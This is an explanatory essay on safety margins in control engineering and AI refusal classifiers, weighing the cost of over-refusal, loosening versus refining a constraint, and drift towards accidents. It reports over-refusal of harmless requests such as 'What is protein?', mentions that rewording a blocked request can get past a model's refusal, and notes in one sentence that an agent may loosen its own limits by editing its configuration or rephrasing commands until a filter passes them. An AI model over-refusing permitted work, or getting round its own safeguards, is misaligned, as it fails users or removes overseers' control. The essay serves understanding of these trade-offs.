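# How conservative safety constraints create pressure to loosen them

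## What makes a safety constraint conservative

A safety constraint limits what a machine or a piece of software may do, to prevent a failure such as a collision or an answer that helps somebody build a weapon. A constraint is conservative if it also forbids things that would have done no harm, as nearly all do. One that allows more is more permissive, and a maximally permissive constraint forbids only what is unsafe. Conservative constraints make systems slower or less useful, or try people's patience, so the people affected have a reason to want them loosened.

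Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s. A body moving at speed v and braking at a steady rate a travels v²/2a before it stops, so with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 metre. But if its engineers have not tested the brakes on every floor and can vouch for only 1 m/s², they must reserve 2 metres. The robot usually stops with a metre to spare, which the engineers reserve because they don't know how well the brakes work on every floor.

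A system that has not yet failed may still be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but no driver can now prevent the crash. The *safe set* excludes such states and contains only those from which some course of action avoids failure for all future time. For the robot at distance d from the wall, this means a speed of at most √(2ad).

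Using the true braking rate in that formula gives the safe set. Using the lower rate that the engineers can guarantee gives the *verified safe region*, the part of the safe set they have proved safe. One metre from the wall, the robot could safely travel at 2 m/s, but the verified region only allows speeds up to 1.41 m/s. Because the maximum speed is proportional to the square root of the braking rate, this limit is 29% lower at every distance.

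The band between the two limits is a *safety margin*. It contains cases that are probably safe but that the engineers block on purpose to allow for error. A *safety filter* enforces the limit by checking each action that the robot's planner proposes and replacing those it judges unsafe, in this case by braking. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues write the ideal filter as an optimisation problem. Among all control signals u(t) that keep the system within its limits for ever, the filter picks the one that minimises ∫‖u(t) − u_des(t)‖ dt, the total departure from the planner's proposed signal, u_des(t). A filter that intervenes only at the edge of the true safe set is called least restrictive, and is discussed in the next section. Real filters keep the system inside the region verified as safe, so they intervene often when that region is small.

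### From the wall to the refused request

A language model that refuses requests works under a constraint of the same kind. Its training, or a separate classifier, blocks requests that seem to call for answers that would lead to harm, along with some that only look similar. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*, and it corresponds to braking a metre early. Similarly, an agent that must ask permission before it runs a command asks about many commands that would have done no harm (a later section covers how users respond).

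*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) formally applies the control theory to AI agents. It defines failure by what happens in the world rather than by the words the model produces. If a shopping agent must leave its owner enough to live on, failure is a bank balance below the monthly cost of living, and the distance to failure is the amount of money above that threshold. The agent then has a safe set, as the robot does. The paper also finds that, while a robot is safe once it has stopped, an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause an accident by declining to act. Its filter therefore learns a recovery action as well as a warning. In simulated driving and online shopping, this filter did better than filters that only flag and block.

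Harmfulness is not a number like a bank balance, and no one can draw the exact boundary of a harmful request, so the comparison with the robot fails here. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Disagreement was greatest in the middle-to-high range. One prompt that split the raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The researchers chose borderline prompts on purpose, so the study is good evidence of where people disagree but not of how often.

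Judges can disagree about what is harmful even when they label the answers instead of the requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one human annotator marked 161 exchanges as harmful, another marked 103, and an automated judge marked 163. The study also tested seven models on 6,000 prompts, 53% of which were labelled malicious. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Whether a request is dangerous therefore depends partly on which model receives it, and a constraint based on the request alone will be wrong for some model.

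In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that their filter holds a model's output at a set distance from a toxicity boundary. They illustrate it on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The mathematics is the same as for the robot. But while engineers can measure the robot's margin on the floor, the toxicity boundary comes from a classifier, so the guarantee is only as good as how well the classifier identifies toxicity.

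### Where the caution comes from

The robot lost its metre because its model was uncertain, as engineering models usually are. As Wabersich and colleagues note, two cars of the same type differ because of manufacturing tolerances, wear and replacement parts, and testing each one in a laboratory is difficult and costly. Engineers therefore rely on bounds, which they can set without knowing the exact value. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) lists physical conservation laws, manufacturers' datasheets and prior tests as the usual sources. The safety proof still holds if the uncertainty is overestimated, so pressure to reduce the estimate has to come from someone who wants better performance.

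Some caution would remain even with perfect knowledge of the system, because computing a safe set is hard. Wabersich and colleagues show this with a pendulum that a motor must hold near upright, within 0.3 radians and 0.6 radians per second. They knew the physics exactly, but the several standard methods they applied gave verified regions of different sizes. The simplest method covered a small part of the permitted states. Another, which computes the safe set point by point on a grid, took about a minute on a laptop and found a much larger region, though the researchers still shrank it by a buffer of 0.02 to allow for numerical error. A filter that planned 20 steps ahead found a region that contained the grid method's, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running.

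The states that separate these regions are all safe, but the weaker methods forbid them for lack of computation. The problem gets worse as the number of state variables grows. The pendulum has two, and its grid had about 20,000 points. At 100 points per variable, a machine with six variables would need a trillion points. Hobbs and colleagues warn that, for complex systems, explicitly computed safe sets "may greatly underapproximate the largest safe set obtainable".

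Worst-case assumptions make a constraint even more conservative. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a robust safe set as the states from which some policy avoids failure under every possible disturbance within given bounds, and adds that a widely used method certifies only a "usually conservative" subset of that set. Yu, in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, describes one standard technique as a two-player game in which the disturbance is an opponent trying to steer the system into failure. Real wind is not an opponent, so a design that can survive the worst case gives up performance in ordinary wind. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that most existing work assumes disturbances with known bounds, which are uncommon in practice and lead to "overly conservative performance".

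These sources of caution add up. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) lists several in its own method. The landing controller uses fixed control limits, although the real ones change with the craft's mass. It prepares for the worst disturbance at every time step, without accounting for how disturbances at different steps are related. One of its algorithms also returns a set smaller than the true one, with an error that grows as the description of the set gets longer. Each simplification is defensible by itself, but it is hard to know how conservative they are together without computing the true set, which they were meant to avoid.

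The most common problem with language models is coarse detection, meaning the system cannot tell a safe request from a similar unsafe one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more bluntly. Yuan and colleagues write that when a model can only comply or refuse, policy researchers must choose between a broad rule such as "never answer virology requests" and the risk of dangerous output. Users of Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, encountered a broad rule of this kind. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered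 a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers instead.

That breadth was partly a choice. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a request had to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers, and that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline as testing went on. Unlike a bound from a datasheet, deliberate caution at launch is something the developer adopts as a temporary measure, and users learn from the first day that it ought to shrink.

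### Loosening and refining

A constraint can block a safe action or request, which is a *false positive*, or let a dangerous one through, which is a *false negative*, or miss. How many of each to accept depends on the setting. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter and pulls it up before it hits the ground. A lift door should err towards false positives, because reopening for nobody is a small annoyance but failing to detect a person can cause injury. Auto GCAS has to produce very few false positives, because each one interrupts a mission. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

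Most detectors give each case a score and block everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer safe cases but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a better detector can reduce one error without increasing the other. The table illustrates this with invented counts for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Detector | Dangerous requests let through (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
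|---|---|---|
| Original detector, strict threshold | 5 | 990 |
| Original detector, looser threshold | 20 | 198 |
| Better detector | 5 | 198 |

*Loosening* means moving the limit so that more gets through, without improving the detector's ability to tell safe from unsafe. In the table, it lets through 792 more harmless requests and 15 more dangerous ones. *Refining* means improving that ability, which lets through the same 792 harmless requests and no more dangerous ones. Somebody with a harmless request cannot tell which of the two the developer has done. Complaints are also not a good measure of a detector's quality, because dangerous requests are rare and most alarms are therefore false. At the strict threshold, the detector is right about 95% of dangerous requests and 90% of harmless ones, yet 990 of the 1,085 requests it blocks are harmless.

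The robot's engineers face the same choice. They refine the constraint if they measure the brakes on every floor the robot will meet, including wet ones, never find a deceleration below 1.5 m/s², and so cut the reserve from 2 metres to 1.33. They could instead make the same cut without the tests, because the robot has always stopped early so far. The robot then drives as it would have after the tests, until it meets a floor that allows only 1 m/s² and hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

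Real changes are often harder to classify as refining or loosening. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier blocks, setting out benign uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The method is refining, and the company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning work that can be used for good or harm. But the announcement gives no miss rate, and its diagram shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests, so the change may also include some loosening.

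Refining a detector also stops helping at some point. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to stop. If an honest request and a malicious one read the same, a detector that uses only the text cannot separate them. The developer then needs other information, such as who is asking, or has to accept either blocking the honest request or allowing the malicious one.

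### Who can loosen a constraint

The developer can change the threshold, the rules or the training. An operator, the business or institution that runs the system, can change any settings the developer has left open. For example, a warehouse can shorten its robots' reserve distance to move more boxes. Users can turn a constraint off if the system allows it, or work around it. Rewording a request may be enough, as with the two fireworks prompts, where one wording got a refusal and the other a full answer.

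Auto GCAS openly gives pilots a good deal of this power. They can choose a "min" mode, which has smaller buffers for low flying but gives less protection, and they can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped win pilots' trust. It also meant that false positives could lead pilots to give up the protection. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no collision coming, would likely make pilots turn the system off. The designers had already asked test pilots to dive at the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on those flights, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

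The constrained agent may also be able to loosen its own limits, by editing its configuration or rephrasing a blocked command until the filter passes it. Most of these parties can loosen a constraint but not refine it. A pilot who can switch off a terrain warning cannot improve the terrain data, and a user who rewords a request does not improve the classifier. The developer usually has to do the refining, using test results and the means to retrain, and this takes longer than moving a threshold.

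## The cost of a constraint in theory

Some of the performance lost to a safety constraint is unavoidable, because the fastest way to do a job is sometimes dangerous. The rest is lost because constraints forbid too much or machines work badly with them, and this part can be recovered without adding any danger. Control theory offers ways to tell the two parts apart, as does reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward.

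### Staying inside the safe set

A set of states is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some choice of controls keeps the system in the set forever. For example, the set of states in which a robot stands still, clear of the wall, is control invariant because the robot can keep standing still. The safe set is the largest control invariant set that contains no failure states, and it is the union of all such sets.

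A filter can keep a system inside a safe set without predicting the whole future. Wabersich and colleagues start from Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a system stays in a set exactly when its motion never points outwards at the boundary. For a robot at distance d from a wall, with speed v and braking rate a, the boundary is where 2ad − v² = 0. Under full braking, d shrinks at rate v and v shrinks at rate a, so 2ad − v² changes at rate −2av + 2av = 0. The robot therefore moves along the boundary and stops at the wall. A least restrictive filter doesn't change the planner's commands until the robot reaches the boundary, and then it brakes fully.

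The smaller region that engineers verify with a lower braking rate is also invariant. Invariance shows that a region is safe, but not that it is as large as possible.

Braking at the last moment is rough on the machine, and it leaves no room for error. A *barrier function* spreads the braking out. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and the filter enforces the condition

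dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge, it may fall only slowly. Since h can never shrink faster than h(0)e^(−αt), it never reaches zero. At each moment the filter picks the control input closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a robot can change speed instantly and the constraint limits its approach speed to αh, where h is its distance from the wall. At 4 metres, the robot can approach at 2 m/s if α is 0.5 per second, or 1 m/s if α is 0.25. At 1 metre, the limits are 0.5 and 0.25 m/s. A robot that always drives at its limit takes about 4.2 seconds to get from 4 metres to half a metre with the higher setting, and 8.3 seconds with the lower one. Halving α therefore makes the robot more cautious but doubles the time it takes.

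Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe a high setting of α as less restrictive but "more myopic". In theory, a robot that changes speed instantly is safe at any setting, but a real robot takes time to brake. With α = 1, the condition allows 10 m/s at a distance of 10 metres, but brakes that deliver 2 m/s² need 25 metres to stop from that speed. Raising α makes the robot faster immediately, and its ordinary behaviour doesn't show when the setting has exceeded what the brakes can handle.

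Choi and colleagues also show that a filter can satisfy its own condition and still do harm. The barrier covers only some of the system's variables, and others may grow without limit while the filter keeps h above zero, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. They also cite earlier work on deadlocks, in which a filtered system settles short of its target.

### When a filter costs nothing

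*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that hard constraints need not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, although several papers on safe reinforcement learning hold that they do.

Oh and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and action determine the next state or its probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. They add a set of failure states and require the policy to avoid them with probability 1. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the safe set.

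They define a perfect safety filter φ by two conditions, which hold in every state s of the safe set:

- Whatever action a the agent proposes, the action φ(s, a) that the filter carries out is safe.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged, so φ(s, a) = a.

A filter that always stops the robot could meet the first condition. The second condition rules out that filter and any other that blocks something harmless.

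The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and does not change over time. It also assumes that the safe set is not empty, that every training episode starts inside it, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules of the environment stay fixed. (There are some technical conditions on the sets and functions as well.) The theorem then has three parts:

1. Whatever policies the learning algorithm tries during training, the filtered system stays in the safe set.
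2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded, discounted rewards also converges with the filter in place.
3. If a trained policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best return that any policy can achieve without ever risking failure.

The first part follows directly from the definitions. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary problem with fixed rules, although the algorithm must still explore enough of it. The third part rests on one equation. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state and E its average over chance. Then

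max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)]

On the left side of the equation, the agent can propose any action and the filter corrects unsafe ones, while on the right the agent can choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. Suppose a robot can choose 1, 2 or 3 m/s, and the filter turns an unsafe 3 into 2. Choosing 2 or 3 then has the same effect, so the best available result is the same as if the robot could choose only 1 or 2. Each application of either side shrinks the error in any initial guess at V by a factor of γ, so repeating either one leads to the same values.

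To test the theory, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In *Goal*, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In *Circle*, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a wall. The car's sensors supplied 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute the safe set exactly. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy to steer away from danger and a neural network to estimate how safe each state is.

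They built two filters from these. One overrides the agent when the estimate drops below a threshold. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback for up to 100 steps, and allows the action only if the car can reach a safe stop. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps in *Goal* and 150,000 in *Circle*. There were no violations in any run with the simulating filter. There were some with the threshold filter, but fewer than with either of two methods without a filter. In *Goal*, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as an agent deterred only by the episode ending after a violation. In *Circle*, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and finished with a clearly higher return, probably because it spent its training driving productively instead of crashing.

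These results fit the theorem but don't test its hardest assumption, because neither filter is perfect. The zero covers only the training of the task policies, not the two million steps needed to train the fallback policy. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the first filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, so even here they chose the safety margin partly for performance.

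They advise training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. A team can reuse one filter for any number of tasks if the machine and the definition of failure stay the same.

### What a smaller verified region takes away

A filter that enforces a verified region smaller than the safe set breaks the second condition. Its outputs exclude some safe actions, so the maximum on the left of the equation runs over fewer options, which often lowers it and can never raise it. More training does not help, because even an agent that has learned perfectly can do no better than the filter allows.

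The robot from the braking example covers the last metre to the wall in 1 second at its true limit. At the limit its engineers can guarantee, it takes 1.41 seconds on every trip until that bound changes. Other tasks might be unaffected because the best safe route never enters the excluded states. Some might become impossible. For example, a robot that must stay 20 centimetres from every wall can never reach a charging point that requires it to come within 10 centimetres of one.

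Wabersich and colleagues measured how much different filters interfere by feeding each an adversarial signal. The signal commanded full force on a pendulum for six seconds, switching direction every two seconds. The filters with the largest verified regions altered the signal least. A simple switching filter with a small region and a predictive filter that planned only two steps ahead altered it most.

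An ideal filter, given the whole signal in advance, did far better than any of the practical filters. It overrode the signal for a little under two seconds at the start and then let everything through. The differences among the practical filters were small by comparison. So some of a practical filter's interference occurs because it has no information about what the planner will request next, and enlarging the region does not remove that part.

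### Why a filtered machine may oscillate

A filter can also reduce performance because the policy it filters was designed for a machine without a filter. Suppose a planner's target is just beyond the safety boundary. When the planner steers towards it, the filter pushes the system back. The new state is safe, so the filter lets the planner's next command through, and the system approaches the boundary again. Engineers call this *chattering*. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) warns that chattering can lead to a safety violation, because the safety proof depends on a model of the machine that engineers may not have checked under such rapid changes of input.

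*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much a safety filter reduced the performance of a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted space. A policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 out of a possible 250 when it flew unfiltered, and 200.2 with the filter on. A policy trained with the filter, and with a penalty for each correction, scored 214.1 under the same filter, and its control inputs changed less than half as fast. Training this way recovered 13.9 of the 21.9 points lost, with no change to the limits.

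The scores varied by about 15 points between runs, so the simulation alone is weak evidence. The difference was clearer on a real drone, where the first kind of policy scored 263.5 out of 375 and the second scored 316.1. But a policy trained without the filter and penalised for breaking the limits scored 311.7. Most of the gain apparently came from teaching the policy to respect the limits, whether with the filter or a penalty.

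Training with a filter also changes the effect of removing it later. The simulated policy that had scored 214.1 with its filter scored 31.2 without it. A policy trained with a penalty for corrections ten times heavier scored 210.7 with or without the filter. An operator would have gained nothing by switching the filter off in either case, but would have gained 21.9 points by doing so with the policy trained in the ordinary way.

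The mismatch can be violent. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, had a humanoid robot copy a reaching motion that passed through a protected zone around a basketball. With a policy trained without the filter, the robot kept reaching for the blocked position. In five of ten trials it thrashed so hard that an operator had to press the emergency stop. After retraining with the filter on, with information about the nearest constraint and penalties for corrections, it completed all ten. The share of time in violation fell from 47% to 8%. (It was above zero because this filter relaxes its constraints when it cannot satisfy them all, and because its model of the robot is imperfect.)

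A second policy, from a different system, needed no emergency stops before or after retraining. Retraining reduced its violations from 7.6% to 5.2% of the time but increased its average tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres.

Sometimes a safety constraint keeps a machine from finishing its task. In Jun and Joa (2026), *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, a simulated car had to park in any one of four places, and a wall blocked the manoeuvre that its policy rated most likely. With a filter that used only this manoeuvre, the car never crashed, but it also failed to park in all 50 trials. With a filter that considered all four of the policy's candidate manoeuvres, it parked in all 50, also without a collision. Both filters predicted two seconds ahead. Without the wall, the car using the first filter parked in none of 50 trials when the filter predicted one second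 ahead, and in all 50 when it predicted two.

Jun and Joa also bound how much return a filter can take from a policy that nobody retrains:

loss ≤ √2 · γA√δ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the filtered policy departs from the original in any state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A is the most that a single action can be better or worse than the policy's usual behaviour. The bound confirms that a filter that changes the policy less can do less damage, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of A√δ is about 14,000.

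The drone and humanoid policies that performed badly had trained on an unfiltered machine. Oh and colleagues train their agent with the filter running, so it learns from what the filtered machine actually does, even though it gets no information about the filter. Their claim that the agent does not need to be told about the filter is therefore consistent with these results.

Even an agent that trains with the filter may fail to find the best policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They prove that treating the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy leads to the same best achievable return. But the filter turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one, an effect they call *action aliasing*. If the limit is 2 m/s, proposals of 3, 5 and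 10 m/s all produce 2 m/s and the same reward. Suppose the best speed is 1.5 m/s. An algorithm that currently proposes 10 m/s can't learn that slower is better by trying 9 m/s, because the actual speed and the reward stay the same.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. The penalty is then 64 units for proposing 10 and 49 for proposing 9, which pushes the algorithm toward lower proposals. But the penalty also changes the goal, and a heavy one can make the agent more cautious than the filter requires. In the drone simulation, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered the filtered score from 214.1 to 202.4.

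When a team adds a filter to a finished policy, the loss it measures comes from both the constraint itself and the mismatch between the filter and a policy trained without it. If the team blames the constraint for all of the loss, it may loosen the constraint when retraining the policy would have been enough.

### Budgets and shadow prices

Many constraints in practice do not demand that failure never happens. They allow a certain amount of it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the usual model, the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent solves

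maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the return of policy π, C(π) its expected total cost, and d the constraint budget. The standard method replaces the hard limit with a price λ ≥ 0 and combines everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm raises λ when the policy's cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget. If the number of states is finite, the problem becomes a linear programme whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. At the solution, λ is the *shadow price*, the rate at which return rises as the budget increases.

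A hypothetical warehouse robot has two policies. The fast one has a return of 10 and an expected 0.4 collisions a day. The slow one has a return of 6 and an expected 0.1 collisions a day. If the robot uses the fast policy on a fraction p of days, its average return is 6 + 4p and it averages 0.1 + 0.3p collisions a day. A budget of 0.10 collisions a day allows only the slow policy. A budget of 0.16 allows p = 0.2, or one fast day in five, and raises the return from 6.0 to 6.8. The shadow price is 0.8/0.06, or about 13.3 units of return per additional collision allowed.

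| Budget (collisions a day) | Share of fast days | Average return | Shadow price of a further rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.16 | 20% | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

Above 0.4, the robot already uses the fast policy every day, so a larger budget adds no reward. The Lagrangian gives the same shadow price. The fast policy is worth 10 − 0.4λ and the slow one 6 − 0.1λ, and these are equal at λ = 13.3. With a budget of 0.16, the algorithm picks the fast policy and exceeds the budget if λ is lower than this, or picks the slow policy and leaves part of the budget unused if λ is higher. Only a mixture of the two uses the budget exactly, so the best policy under a constraint may have to be partly random.

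The shadow price is a natural measure of the pressure on a constraint, because it is the gain from moving the limit a little. The same calculation works for a request filter. In the earlier table of invented counts, loosening the original detector let through about 53 more harmless requests for each extra miss. A developer who thinks one miss is less serious than refusing 53 harmless requests has a reason to loosen the detector.

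Refining can raise this price. Suppose better sensors cut the fast policy's cost from 0.4 to 0.2. With the budget still at 0.16, the robot can now be fast on 60% of days, and its return rises from 6.8 to 8.4 with no more collisions. Each further unit of budget now adds 40 units of return instead of 13.3, which strengthens the case for loosening the budget slightly. The case for loosening it a lot is weaker, because the total still to be gained has halved from 3.2 to 1.6.

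### Compared with which policy?

The claims that safety reduces reward and that it doesn't are both correct, because they use different baselines. Suppose the warehouse robot has a third policy, crawling, which has a return of 4 and never causes a collision. If collisions are forbidden, crawling is the best of the three policies. By the theorem of Oh and colleagues, an agent trained under a perfect filter will reach 4, so the filter doesn't reduce the return compared with the best safe policy. Compared with the best policy of any kind, the same rule lowers the return by 6.

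Suppose the engineers have verified only part of the safe set, which lowers the return to 3, and they attach the filter to a policy trained without it, which lowers the return to 2.5. The manager sees a robot that achieves 2.5 when it could achieve 10. Retraining would recover 0.5 of the missing 7.5, and verifying more of the safe set would recover 1, so only the remaining 6 requires the company to accept collisions. But removing the filter would recover all 7.5 in an afternoon.

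Published comparisons need the same care. Jun and Joa report a return of 528 for their unfiltered parking policy, measured without obstacles, and 366 for their own filter in the blocked layout. The gap therefore includes the return that any safe driver would lose by driving around obstacles.

### What an average budget leaves out

A budget for expected cost does not distinguish between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. If scraping a shelf counts as 1 unit of cost, one robot can use up a budget of 0.1 units a day by scraping a shelf every ten days. Another can use up the same budget with an accident a thousand times as bad once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Both satisfy the constraint, but the second robot has no accidents on its record for most of those 27 years.

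Discounting makes this worse. The usual model discounts costs the same way as rewards, so with γ = 0.99 a disaster 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of one that happens now. Oh and colleagues therefore object that constrained Markov decision processes "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures". Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter limit that must hold at every step. Learning under it is harder, and engineers often enforce it with a separate safety filter.

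The strictest rule, which requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, works only if engineers can bound the disturbances a system might face. If a large enough gust could strike a drone at any moment, even with a tiny probability, the drone has no safe set. Nobody can bound what users will do with a language model's answers, so a developer who wants the model to be useful has to accept a probability of failure above zero.

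## Theories of why safety margins shrink

The shadow price of a constraint measures the gain from loosening it slightly, but not whether anyone will loosen it or notice if they go too far. The best-known answers to those questions come from research on industrial accidents. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how everyday pressures move work towards danger, and the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how the people doing the work come to see the danger as normal.

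### Work drifts towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures a workplace as a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workloads and accidents. Within those limits, people can do a job in many ways, and they keep trying small variations. Workers notice which variations take less effort, and managers encourage the ones that cost less. Both pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overwork, so Rasmussen expects it to migrate towards the limit where accidents happen. Safety campaigns counter this movement, but only while they continue.

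In Rasmussen's account, safety margins can shrink without anyone choosing danger. A hazardous plant usually has several layers of protection, so a worker who skips one check sees nothing go wrong. Whether the next shortcut is safe depends on which checks other people have skipped, which the worker cannot see. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to decay when the pressure to save money dominates.

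His evidence comes mostly from investigations of accidents, including those at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrügge and Chernobyl. He traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrügge to decisions about the ship's stability, the design of berths in two ports, excess cargo and passengers, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. Different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep its own costs down.

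This model gives a reason to distrust very conservative constraints. Rasmussen argues that excessive margins are "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure", and that working close to a known boundary may be safer. He recommends finding the boundary, making it visible and letting people practise near it, which refines the constraint more than it loosens it. He also warns that people tend to use up any extra margin, citing radar and anti-lock brakes. If a redesign widens the margin but makes loss of control more sudden, the system may be less safe.

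### How a warning becomes normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed to hold back hot gas. NASA had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights but kept flying. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

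Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that she started with the same view but had to abandon it after finding that three of the most controversial alleged rule violations had complied with NASA's rules. The commission was also angry that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint", but at NASA a waiver was a signed exception that followed an extra engineering review.

Vaughan found a sequence of decisions that recurred from launch to launch. Engineers expected the design to prevent any O-ring damage. When damage appeared, they analysed it as a possible danger, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. After a successful flight, that decision became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. In Rasmussen's model, work moves towards a boundary that people cannot see clearly,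 and in Vaughan's account the engineers' estimate of that boundary moves too, even though they complete the required paperwork at every step.

The same thing could happen with the robot from the earlier sections, which should stop a metre from the wall. One day it stops at 70 centimetres. Its engineers find dust on the floor, sweep it up and note that 70 centimetres is still plenty. When the robot later stops at 55 centimetres, they compare that with 70 centimetres instead of the required metre.

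Vaughan gives several reasons why nobody at NASA stopped the process. Flights without damage followed damaged ones, so each repair seemed to have worked. Some damage had unusual causes that engineers did not expect to recur, such as three nights of record cold before a launch in January 1985. Damage also became routine as it became more frequent. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent more time on parachutes because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive rocket, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". By the time a risk assessment reached the top level of review, day-long arguments had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes.

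Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. This is far more detail than Rasmussen gives on any of his cases, but it covers only one series of decisions at one agency.

A second case is the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes NASA's experience with foam as "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger deviations. After a large piece hit another shuttle in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given earlier foam losses. They then postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

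### The charge of hindsight

After any accident, some earlier decisions look like steps towards it. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that accidents that seemed to refute a theory of safety are often seen in hindsight as examples of an existing one. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) criticise the field's methods more broadly, arguing that theorists rarely turn their ideas into testable predictions and that accidents are poor evidence because investigators have already selected and interpreted the facts. A single rare, complex event also fits too many explanations to show which is right.

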